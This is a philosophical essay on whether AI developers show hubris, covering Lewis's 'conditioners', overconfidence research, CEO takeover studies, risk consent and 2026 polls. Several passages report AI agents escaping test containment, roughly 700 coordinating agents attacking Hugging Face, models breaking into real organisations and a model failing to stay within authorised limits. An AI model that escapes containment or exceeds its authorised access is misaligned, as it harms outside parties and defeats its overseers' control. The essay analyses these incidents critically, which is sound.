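Carlsmith shares much of the deep atheists' outlook and warns against rejecting a belief merely because it could justify frightening behaviour. But he thinks they overlook what people already know about living with others who want different things. You may be sure that your neighbour would enjoy a better hobby than his dull one, but that doesn't entitle you to rearrange his garden, although you could rightly interfere if he were torturing somebody there. Over centuries of conflict, people have worked out norms of boundaries, property, tolerance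 and power-sharing that don't assume anyone's values are correct.

These norms limit what a person may do, and they bind without a god. They restrict mastery over other people rather than mastery in general. A person may master mathematics, the violin or a virus, because none of these belongs to anybody else, but he does wrong when he tries to master his neighbour.

A critic can consistently accuse the same developer of wanting too much control and of having too little, because a developer may want to run everything and still be unable to control his own AI. If he misjudges how well he can control it, that is overconfidence, a separate fault. But the critic has to say which complaint he is making. If he treats every new safeguard as evidence of wanting too much control and every relaxed one as recklessness, no developer could satisfy him.

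### Choosing what a mind will value

The fear of too much control is strongest where developers decide what an AI system will care about. Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* takes up a warning by the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who argued in the 1940s that man's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Lewis imagined a generation that had learned to shape human character at will, in which a few hundred "conditioners" would decide what everybody after them valued. The last human beings would be the least free, despite their wonderful machines.

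Lewis didn't object to teaching values. He compared a good teacher to an old bird teaching young birds to fly, and a conditioner to a poultry-keeper, who makes birds one way or another for purposes they know nothing about. In his example, a Roman father tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. A father who believes this is handing on what he takes to be the truth, but one who merely finds it useful for sons to believe it is producing propaganda.

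Lewis thought the difference depended on an objective moral law that binds teacher and pupil alike. Without one, he said, a ruler is a tyrant and obedience is slavery. Kahane, by contrast, is cheerful about a world without ranks. If Lewis is right, an unbeliever who gives up the cosmic order also gives up any grounds for objecting to the poultry-keeper.

He seems to be wrong about that. One can tell the two Roman fathers apart without settling whether morality is objective, by asking whether each father lives by what he teaches, would tell his son why he teaches it, and would tolerate the son's later rejecting it. Carlsmith similarly points out that people already distinguish brainwashing from rational debate, and thinks this distinction can survive even if values are ultimately subjective. He is less confident that AI companies observe it. He thinks they now do things to AI systems that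 would be totally unacceptable to do to people, and that these will be hard to excuse if the systems ever come to matter morally in their own right.

Sandel's advice to leave the unbidden alone doesn't transfer to AI, because an AI system has no inheritance to respect. If parents decline to choose a child's genes, the child gets a mixture of theirs, and hundreds of thousands of years of human experience suggest that this usually works. If a developer declines to choose an AI's values, the system still gets dispositions from other sources, such as the text the company collected and the behaviour that made money. Carlsmith uses the story of God giving his creatures freedom to argue that a maker who leaves his creatures' characters to a random process has still decided how they get them.

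### Two builders

Suppose a builder wants an AI that always obeys her and has no aims except hers.

If her system is only a tool, her wish is as ordinary as a driver's wish for brakes that work every time, which nobody calls hubris, even though she looks like the purest example of Sandel's drive to mastery. If the system has experiences and interests, she is like the poultry-keeper, and she is planning to own the kind of "virtual slaves" that worried the President's Commission. Nobody can yet tell her which it is. She isn't at fault for not knowing, but she would be if she didn't care about the answer.

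Williams's healthy respect counts in her favour, up to a point, because insisting on an off switch for something that may be more powerful than you is a precaution, much like taking a rope up a mountain.

Kahane defends parents who choose embryos, but he concedes that a person can lose touch with reality when the world grants every wish at once, as happens to a spoiled child. This concession is a bigger problem for a builder of powerful AI than for those parents, because they will spend years raising a child who argues with them, while her system may never refuse her. If the system is very capable, it could also remove most of the other things that resist her.

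One could find out why she wants obedience by asking what would persuade her to relax her control. Suppose her system declines to certify a bridge, and the engineers who check its work find it has been right about bridges a hundred times in a row. If she wanted obedience because nobody could yet test the system's judgement, she now has a reason to let it refuse in cases like this. If she still insists on obedience, she wants it for its own sake.

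Another builder expects AI to replace humanity, welcomes this, and does not want to control what comes next. The enthusiasts Bill Gurley described were excited about a species superior to humans, but they did not necessarily want it to replace us.

If humility were simply openness to the unbidden, the successor builder would be the humblest man in the industry, because he is willing to let go of everything, including other people's lives. This is a serious problem with using Sandel's test alone. Sandel offers a partial answer when he discusses Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who wrote in the 1960s that human beings could be "the agent of transition to a whole new pitch of evolution", and called this a cosmic event. Sandel heard a Promethean self-image in these words. The successor builder may claim a similar role, and if he does, he still sees himself as important to a future he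 has given up controlling.

Kahane's argument also counts against a builder who says that evolution wants a successor to humanity. If there is no cosmic hierarchy, nobody can object that AI would usurp humanity's place in it, but nobody can claim that AI is the next step up either. Saying that evolution wants a successor brings back the order that atheists gave up. Carlsmith makes the same complaint about people who worship whatever wins, although he thinks that very few enthusiasts for rapid progress go that far. He asks whether they would still cheer if the winner put people in camps, or if it were a mindless grey slime that ate their mothers. Physics suggests that empty space will win in the end, so people who only want to be on the winning side should cheer for that.

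A more thoughtful successor builder would say that he favours AI because its minds will be happier and wiser than ours, not because it will win. He could be right about the minds, but it doesn't follow that they should replace anyone. Carlsmith describes the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that there was some reason not to tear down his college, All Souls, even to build something better, because it already existed and was valuable. Cohen allowed that other reasons could outweigh this one. The reason is presumably much stronger against replacing eight billion people, who would object to being replaced.

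Nussbaum's account has limited force against a builder who wants AI to succeed humanity. Odysseus turned down a different sort of life for himself, but this builder isn't seeking one, and he may understand perfectly well what sort of life he has. He thinks a different sort of being should have the world instead, and showing that its life would not be a better life for us doesn't refute him.

He finds the charge of Promethean fear the hardest to answer, because he proposes to meet something far stronger than himself with goodwill as his only preparation. Carlsmith compares this attitude to that of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent his summers among Alaska's grizzly bears and treated them with great gentleness. One of them eventually killed and ate him. Treadwell was sincere and had accepted the risk for himself, but the attack also killed his girlfriend, Amie Huguenard.

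## Hubris as overconfidence

Hubris, understood as overconfidence, is a settled, self-flattering tendency to overrate what one knows or can control, and to discount correction. A grizzly killed Timothy Treadwell after he had spent thirteen summers among the bears in Alaska. He was a daredevil if he knew how likely an attack was and went anyway. But if he thought the bears would never hurt him because he understood them so well, he was overconfident, and each summer he survived would have made him harder to persuade otherwise.

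Hubris in this sense is a tendency to be overconfident in ways that flatter oneself, and to resist correction. One bad forecast doesn't show it, because everybody makes bad forecasts. "Thinking big", the Greek phrase that Cairns and Fisher argued about, doesn't show it either, because someone can think big and be right. A man who is far too sure that it will rain tomorrow isn't hubristic unless he is a weather forecaster, because otherwise the error doesn't flatter him. A surgeon who overrates her skill, but who checks her results every year and believes them, will not stay overconfident for long.

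The philosopher Tanesini (2022), in *Precis of The Mismeasure of the Self*, a summary of her 2021 book, traces such errors to what people want from their opinions of themselves. People who want to know the truth about their abilities look for relevant evidence, while people who mainly need to feel good about themselves pick out the evidence that helps them do so. Tanesini (2024), in *Precis*, adds that the need to feel good biases how much evidence they require before making up their minds. Her example is a person who is proud of his mathematics, brags about it, and gets defensive when anyone criticises his work.

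On this account, two developers could hold the same false belief about their safeguards even though only one of them is hubristic. The other may have honestly wanted to know the truth but had misleading evidence. Tanesini thinks a humble person can be wrong about himself in this way.

This makes the charge hard to prove. Tanesini warns that motives are so hard to know that any accusation of vice runs a serious risk of being false. The accused is no better placed to judge, because she thinks these vices keep people from noticing that they have them. She also thinks it is pointless to try to reason someone out of one. If she is right, sending a hubristic developer a list of his failures won't cure him, though a developer's response to such a list would be a good way to tell whether he is hubristic.

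### Arrogance, recklessness and negligence

Tanesini treats hubris as a deep form of arrogance, with feelings of invulnerability and contempt for supposed inferiors. In *Intellectual Virtues* (2007), Robert Roberts and Jay Wood define arrogance as inferring from one's supposed superiority that one is entitled to something one isn't. This definition separates arrogance from overconfidence. An engineer who interrupts everyone because she thinks she is the cleverest person in the room is arrogant, even if she is right about that and her forecasts are excellent. A colleague who listens politely to everybody can still be far too sure that his off switch will work.

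In *Stubborn Fools and the Arrogantly Open-minded*, Callahan (2025) argues that overconfidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for intellectual arrogance, which she describes as letting one's ego distract one from thinking well. In one of her examples, Jim is certain that the roulette wheel must come up black because it hasn't for so long. He won't listen to the explanation of why he is wrong, but he may just be tired or drunk rather than arrogant. In another example, Sam reads some obscure threads on Reddit and at once gives up her lifelong belief that fluoride is good for teeth, partly because her new belief makes her feel special. Psychologists' questionnaires on intellectual humility, Callahan notes, mostly ask people whether they would change their minds, so Sam would presumably do well on them.

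Callahan admits she would be slow to believe her friend Madeline steals from the grocery store. An AI developer might likewise be slow to believe bad news about a model because he built it with people he loves. His overconfidence would come more from affection than from pride.

A reckless person may estimate the risk accurately and take it anyway, so recklessness doesn't require hubris. Neither does negligence. Someone may fail to look for risks because he is sure of himself, but also because he is lazy or short of money. If a farmer leaves a gate unlocked and the bull gets out, the neighbours need to know why he didn't check it before they can call him hubristic.

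In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport calls the hacking experiments that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 "reckless" and later "negligent". Both could be true of different parts of the work. But he explains the conduct by saying that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. That is a kind of zealotry, and it doesn't require overconfidence, because a zealot may know that his safeguards are weak.

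### Diagnosing politicians

David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, proposed with the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson in 2009 that power can change a leader's personality. They called the result "hubris syndrome" and gave fourteen criteria, which Bushnell (2014), in *Interview with the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, reprints. Seven overlap with the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder and two with those for other disorders. Owen and Davidson thought the remaining five were unique to the syndrome:

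- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation
- using the royal "we" or the third person
- being unshakably sure that history or God will vindicate one
- being restless, reckless and impulsive
- letting a broad moral vision excuse one from considering practicality, cost or outcome

A leader has the syndrome if he meets at least three of the fourteen criteria, including at least one of those five. The number of different trios that would qualify him is

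$$\binom{14}{3} - \binom{9}{3} = 364 - 84 = 280,$$

so two leaders could both have the syndrome without sharing a single symptom. A leader who refers to himself in the third person, worries too much about his image, and prefers actions that make him look good would qualify, even if all his forecasts came true. The criteria therefore cover a good deal besides overconfidence, including plain vanity.

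In *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, Selten (2023) proposes stricter criteria for hubris syndrome. He would require grandiosity and at least one of irresponsibility, impulsivity, recklessness or lack of planning, because he argues that arrogant people who restrain themselves do little harm. These traits would have to appear or grow markedly after the person gained power or great success. But Selten sees no easy way to test whether two psychiatrists would agree on a diagnosis, because leaders with the syndrome won't sit for an interview. He suggests recruiting successful young politicians and businesspeople before they become powerful and following them over time.

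Other researchers have tried to diagnose leaders from their speeches. Selten cites studies in which affected leaders used "we" more often relative to "I", and *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* set out to identify affected Hungarian prime ministers from similar markers. Such comparisons require someone to have already decided which leaders are hubristic. The head of a company also has reasons unrelated to hubris for saying "we".

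In *Hubris syndrome*, Owen (2008) named David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, George W. Bush and Tony Blair as having the condition, and the list in The Independent adds Neville Chamberlain. Owen already knew how the prime ministers had left office and how badly the Iraq war had gone, and he had sat opposite Thatcher in Parliament. His main evidence against Bush and Blair is that they failed to plan for what would follow the invasion of Iraq. One of the fourteen criteria requires that "things go wrong" because the leader was too self-confident to worry about details, so an equally self-confident leader with better luck would not meet it.

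Owen also reports that the symptoms usually fade when a leader loses power. If so, the syndrome may be more an effect of the job than a settled vice, and a hubristic chief executive's replacement might soon develop it too.

### Measuring it in chief executives

Economists have had more data to work with, from company takeovers. The buyer usually pays a premium over the market price, and its shareholders often lose money as a result. The economist Richard Roll suggested in 1986 that the cause was hubris, or, in words that *Acquisition Premia* quotes, "the overbearing presumption of bidders that their valuations are correct".

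Roll's argument works even if bidders are right on average. Someone who values a company at less than its market price doesn't bid, so the bids come disproportionately from people who have valued it too highly. A sensible bidder lowers his offer to allow for this, while a hubristic one assumes that he is right and the market is wrong. The same thing could happen among AI companies, because the one that most underestimates the danger of a system is the most likely to build it.

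Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick tested the idea in 1997 on 106 large acquisitions. They measured the chief executive's hubris indirectly, using the buying company's recent performance, recent press praise for the chief executive, and a measure of self-importance based on how much more the chief executive earned than the next-highest-paid executive. Each of these indicators, and a combination of all three, was associated with higher premiums, and the link was stronger where the board had many insiders or the chief executive chaired it. *Toads and acquisitions* (2008) calls the counting of favourable press articles "slightly mischievous". The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more when the indicators of hubris were higher. This counts against the objection that the press praises able people, who could afford to pay more because they would run the new company better.

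A better measure uses stock options, which let an executive buy shares in his company at a fixed price until a certain date. Once the market price is well above the fixed price, a cautious chief executive exercises his options and sells the shares, because his job and most of his wealth already depend on that one company. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, classed chief executives who held such options until they were about to expire as overconfident. Their data covered large US companies from 1980 to 1994, and they got similar results when they instead classed executives by whether the press described them as "confident" or "optimistic".

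Malmendier and Tate report that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher for overconfident chief executives. If an ordinary chief executive has a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, an overconfident one has a chance of about 15.5%. When an overconfident executive announced a bid, his company's share price fell by 0.9% on average, compared with 0.12% for the others. NBER's *CEO Overconfidence, Corporate Investment, and the Market's Reaction* explains that overconfidence doesn't always lead to more deals. An executive who thinks the market undervalues his company's shares will be reluctant to pay with them, so the effect is strongest in companies with plenty of cash or room to borrow.

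Holding options is also some evidence of sincerity. Knowledge at Wharton's *CEO Overconfidence and the Urge to Merge* contrasts the overconfidence theory with the view that executives buy companies to get more pay and attention. An executive who leaves his own money in the company seems to believe what he tells shareholders, but he might simply enjoy risk rather than overrate himself. Malmendier and Tate considered this explanation, which is difficult to rule out from behaviour alone.

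### Judging with hindsight

These studies of takeovers look for signs of overconfidence other than the failure itself, which most accusations of hubris don't do. *The origin of failure* (2017) lists Enron, WorldCom, Parmalat and several other corporate disasters that people have "anecdotally attributed" to hubris. But former chief executives of Enron and WorldCom went to prison for fraud, and someone who falsifies a company's accounts may know better than anyone how badly it is doing. Such lists also leave out companies that prospered under equally arrogant bosses.

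Knowing the result also changes how people judge the decision. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people thought the outcome of a historical episode had been more likely if they knew it had happened. Someone who reads about an escaped AI agent will similarly tend to think the escape was easy to foresee.

The remedy is to write down how confident the developer was before anyone knows what happened, and to include the cases that went well.

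### Two developers and twenty tests

Suppose that two AI developers, Ada and Ben, each run 20 tests of whether an AI agent will stay inside a closed computer system. Before the tests, Ada predicts that the agent will get out 1% of the time, and Ben predicts 15%. The agent gets out in three of each developer's 20 tests.

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of three or more failures in 20 is

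$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}.$$

This is about 0.1% for Ada's 1% and about 60% for Ben's 15%. Exactly three failures are about 250 times as likely at Ben's rate as at Ada's. Even an observer who first thought 1% was ten times as plausible as 15% for Ada's system should now think 15% is about 25 times as plausible as 1%.

Ada has two possible defences. If a thousand developers each had a true failure rate of 1% and ran 20 tests, about one of them would see three or more failures by chance, and the newspapers would report on that one. Her tests may also not have been independent. If one wrong setting caused all three escapes, she made only one mistake, and the chance of at least one failure in 20 tests at a 1% rate is 18%, which isn't remarkable.

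If neither defence works, Ada was overconfident, but she made an ordinary error if she then raises her estimate and repairs the system. The charge of hubris fits her well if she instead keeps saying 1% and finds a new excuse after every batch of tests, always in her own favour.

On this evidence Ben is well calibrated, so it would be unfair to call him overconfident. But with a 15% chance of escape in each test, the agent had a 96% chance of getting out at least once in 20 tests. Ben was doing sensible research if the closed system sat inside another one that would catch the agent. But if other people's computers lay just outside, he went ahead knowing that the agent would almost certainly reach them. Unless he had an extremely good reason, that was reckless, and arguably worse than what Ada did, since she at least thought those computers were safe.

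### What AI developers have done

AI developers don't seem to have published predicted failure rates before the tests that went wrong in 2026, so nobody can do this calculation for them. The evidence on whether they are overconfident is rougher.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". A four-year deadline for a problem that nobody knew how to solve looks overconfident, but OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success wasn't guaranteed, so it was more a target than a forecast. Commercial pressure also explains better than overconfidence why the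 team lasted less than a year.

The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking ability. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already made it public. A developer can judge the risk correctly, as Ben did, and still lose control of an agent, but OpenAI's failure to notice suggests that it thought it had more control than it did.

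Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which sounds more like carelessness than overconfidence, although a less confident company might have checked the settings. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a chatbot outside the system meant to contain it, according to the Press Trust of India. One failure could be bad luck, but by September nobody at OpenAI could still have assumed that agents stay contained.

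The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts grade the companies. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for AI that could threaten humanity. A low grade shows that a company's plans are poor, but it is evidence of overconfidence only if the company believes they are good.

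Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that there is still no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and that it isn't clear one is on the way. Salon quotes this but places him at OpenAI, while Prospect correctly places him at Anthropic. Salon also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no one is prepared for the consequences of machine intelligence continuing to rise so fast.

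Hubinger says he doesn't have a plan, so it is hard to call him overconfident about one. He is more like Ben. He works for a company that is building AI despite the odds he gives that it will kill everyone, so critics can ask him what could justify the risk. He can fairly answer that his own job is to look for the missing plan, but the people who decide what to train have more to justify.

The companies have also accepted correction, sometimes when it delayed their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in August the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After the September escape, OpenAI said it would pause all other training,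 testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Someone with Ada's worst habits would have made an excuse and carried on. But the summer's pauses are weaker evidence of a willingness to listen than they might seem, because they followed failures that outsiders already knew about, when carrying on would have been embarrassing.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against the charge of overconfidence. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI found the problem itself, before customers were exposed to it. An executive who thought he could control whatever he made would have released the model, perhaps with a promise to fix it later.

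The developers therefore seem to have been overconfident about something fairly modest, whether a test environment would hold, and to have become less so since July. Some of their own staff are openly doubtful about aligning superintelligence, so recklessness is the more serious charge there. A company may still act more confidently than the people in it. If everyone at a meeting has doubts but thinks the others have none, the company will go ahead as though it were certain. Owen thinks collective hubris is not uncommon in business, and wants case studies of BP and of the banks RBS and HBOS.

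### Building superintelligence and controlling it

Some critics think the developers' real delusion is believing they could build a superintelligence at all. Salon calls the idea that OpenAI or Anthropic could make a model capable of ending humanity "self-flattery". Prospect says technology companies promoted a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and "now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this view, the developers' warnings are also a form of boasting, much as Gurley and Calacanis suspected.

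A man is probably flattered to think that the fate of the world depends on his work, but he could still be right. A surgeon may enjoy being the only person who can perform an operation, but that doesn't make her wrong about the operation. Vanity also doesn't easily explain why people who don't build AI believe in the danger. Prospect itself mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They may enjoy being prophets, but they can't be boasting about their product. It is also odd for a vain engineer to say that he may not be able to control what he makes.

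Newport says flatly that the labs have "no idea how to create such machines" and are many key innovations away. He could be right, but he should be held to the same standard of calibration as the people he criticises. One reader replied under his post that the best models had scored less than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. The reader exaggerates a little. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. Either score is an enormous rise from 0.5% in March. Doing well on a puzzle test isn't superintelligence, but anyone who was sure in March that progress was about to stall should reconsider.

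The charge that developers overrate their ability to build superintelligence conflicts with the charge that they will build it and overrate their ability to control it, because they can't lose control of something they can't build. A critic who is certain that superintelligence is impossible therefore can't consistently warn that developers will unleash it.

A less certain critic can make both complaints in part. Suppose a developer thinks he has a 90% chance of building a superintelligence and, if he does, a 10% chance of losing control of it. A critic puts the figures at 30% and 50%. (Again, the numbers are invented.) She thinks he overrates himself on both counts, and her estimate of the overall danger is higher than his:

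$$0.3 \times 0.5 = 15\%, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.1 = 9\%.$$

But the more confident she is that he can't build it, the less she has to fear from his losing control of it. If she lowers her estimate of his chance of building it from 30% to 1%, she must also put the chance that he builds it and loses control at 1% or less, however careless she thinks he is.

A critic who thinks a developer has no chance of succeeding can still argue from the developer's own beliefs, as Vance did. Salon makes this kind of argument when it takes Altman and Amodei at their word "for the sake of argument" and asks at what point they should be blamed for starting up the machines they describe. The argument can show that a developer is acting badly by his own standards, which is a serious criticism, but it gives other people no reason to expect a catastrophe.

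Newport avoids the difficulty by worrying about today's agents rather than superintelligence. He thinks that chasing superintelligence makes the labs careless with the agents they already have, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He can consistently hold that OpenAI overrates both its chances of building a superintelligence and its control over its present agents. The attack on Hugging Face supports his claim about the agents, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is a fairy tale.

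## Hubris as deciding for everyone

Ben, the developer who correctly expected his AI agent to escape in 15% of tests, was not overconfident. But the people whose computers were just outside his test system could still have asked what gave him the right to expose them to that risk. His accurate estimate doesn't answer this charge of arrogated authority.

Journalists were making this complaint about AI by 2023. A Vox reporter objected in *AI that’s smarter than humans?* that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone that AGI should exist. The reporter added that people were arguing about how to control such a system, but hardly anyone was asking whether the public wanted it.

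### The argument in steps

As a charge of vice, the complaint runs like this:

1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a grave risk.
2. Anyone who knowingly imposes a grave risk on people without authorization gives his own judgement a standing it lacks.
3. Developers have no such authorization.
4. So developers who build superintelligence arrogate authority.
5. Doing this habitually is a vice.

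In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) asks you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead begins to rise, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman had much more to offer than five minutes, but he would also be risking many more lives, and nobody knew the odds. Unlike the driver, he had not asked the people he would put at risk.

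OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed. This doesn't answer Häggström's objection, because people can object to someone else risking their lives even if no one is hurt.

Some critics of the industry would reject the first premise. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is "technofascists". If she is right, the argument fails as it stands. But Altman and Amodei can't easily make the same objection, because Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25%, as Häggström notes.

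It is less clear how big a risk has to be before taking it requires anyone's permission. Häggström wouldn't mind a manoeuvre with a $10^{-30}$ chance of a fatal crash, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving $n$ releases would be $0.98^n$, which falls below one half at the 35th release.

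Aaronson treats the acceptable level of risk as a matter of individual judgement. That would suit a motorcyclist deciding how fast to ride, but a developer who acts on a 2% limit also imposes that risk on a neighbour whose limit is one in a million.

People can also make this complaint without mentioning extinction. Häggström points out that even if the companies' plans succeed, they will probably disrupt the whole job market. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he says of AI. His complaint is weaker than the taxi passenger's, because inventors have always changed other people's jobs without asking them.

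### Drivers and factories

Every driver imposes some risk on pedestrians without asking, and few drivers are arrogant. This may seem to refute the second premise, but the risk from one careful driver is tiny, and most pedestrians also benefit from the roads. The driver also has a licence and insurance, and can expect to answer in court if he hits someone.

Factories are a closer comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory gives each of 100,000 neighbours an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, or about one expected death every ten years. Suppose also that building a superintelligence gives each of eight billion people a 1% chance of dying. Each person's risk is then 10,000 times a neighbour's yearly risk from the factory, and the expected number of deaths is 80 million.

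Irreversibility affects who has the authority to take a risk, as well as the size of the loss. People exercise much of their control over a factory after it opens, when inspectors can fine the owner, injured neighbours can sue, and the town can close it. If an AI kills everyone, none of this can happen, so any authorization has to come beforehand.

The neighbours can also move away. Moving is expensive, and poor families often can't afford it, but an owner can sometimes plausibly claim that the people who stayed had accepted the risk. The builders of a superintelligence can't claim this, because nobody can move away from it.

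The premise must therefore include both "grave" and "knowingly". A driver who hits someone while reading a text message is guilty of negligence rather than of giving his own judgement special standing, because he wasn't exercising any judgement.

### Substitutes for consent

Nobody could get the consent of eight billion people. Doctors need a patient's informed consent, but Häggström points out that extending this requirement to large engineering projects would give every person a veto, effectively banning any project that affects many people. Under that rule, a city could never add fluoride to its water. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called "informed consent", because individuals can't opt out. A critic who demands everyone's consent is therefore asking too much, and has to say what would be enough instead.

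Legal permission is the easiest substitute for public consent to get. American law doesn't forbid anyone to build a superintelligence. Mousicos (2026) notes in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that by the end of October, no federal AI law had followed Trump's September summit with AI leaders. A developer can say that in a free country people may do whatever the law allows, which is a good rule for opening a bakery, partly because courts can deal with a bad baker afterwards. But licensing requires officials to consider the risk and accept it, and no official has done that for superintelligence.

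Even a licence would come from one government, and the United States has about 4% of the world's people. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 had their government's full approval. Häggström recalls that there was some doubt whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The physicists thought this very unlikely, but a technical report dated the following year still called further work on the question "highly desirable". A farmer in Peru had as much to lose as one in New Mexico, and nobody in Washington was entitled to accept the risk for him.

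A developer who paid people fairly for bearing the risk would not need their votes. American regulators value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, a fair payment for a 1% chance of death is $100,000, and paying eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. Paying poor people less would lower the total, but few would call that fair. A developer might reply that AI will bring everyone far more than $100,000 in cures and cheap goods, but those benefits arrive only if things go well, so people who lose the gamble get nothing. In any case, paying people for something they never agreed to sell is compulsory purchase, which needs the backing of law.

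Democratic approval comes closest to consent, because people on the losing side at least had a vote. Häggström thinks such approval would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. By the autumn of 2026, AI had become prominent in the American midterm campaigns. But Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so it was hard to know whom to vote for.

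In September Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. If Congress debated the bill seriously and voted it down, developers would have better authorization than they have now, since elected representatives would have decided the question. They still wouldn't have permission to take any risk they liked, because a majority that votes to expose everyone to a large chance of death wrongs the people who voted no.

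### What people have signed and told pollsters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety lists five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. More than 71,000 people have signed.

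The number of objectors shows that consent isn't unanimous, but not what most people think. The condition that the public must buy in matters more. At present, developers may go ahead unless someone stops them, but under the Statement public silence would count against them. The Statement doesn't specify how strong the buy-in must be, or in which countries.

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026. The communications firm Bryson Gillette, whose survey Mousicos describes, asked about superintelligence. The AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) all covered the speed of AI development. For The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), interviewers asked Georgia voters who should make the rules.

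| Poll | Sample | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, late September | Should companies build AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything"? | 58% opposed |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September | Which of four options for AI companies is closest to your view? | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
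| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 US adults, 16–18 September | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, 7–15 October | Should the government do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 7 in 10 said yes |

The wording explains some of the differences. Three in ten people chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll and hardly anyone did in CBS's, but Quinnipiac's option was to stop only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while CBS's apparently had no end point. Bryson Gillette asked about *companies* building superintelligence, so someone who would welcome a government project might have said they were opposed.

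The Future of Life Institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults just before it published the Statement. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that 64% agreed with the institute's position and 5% supported the status quo. The institute is campaigning for a ban, so it has an interest in that result, but the 64% figure is close to Bryson Gillette's 58% and to the 63% of voters who told YouGov in 2023 that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence.

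People can use AI and still want it regulated, which weakens the argument a developer might make that people approve of AI by using it. Julie Durham, a Georgia Republican who jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that both the government and the companies should regulate it. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 50% of Americans called AI good for them personally, while 57% called it bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

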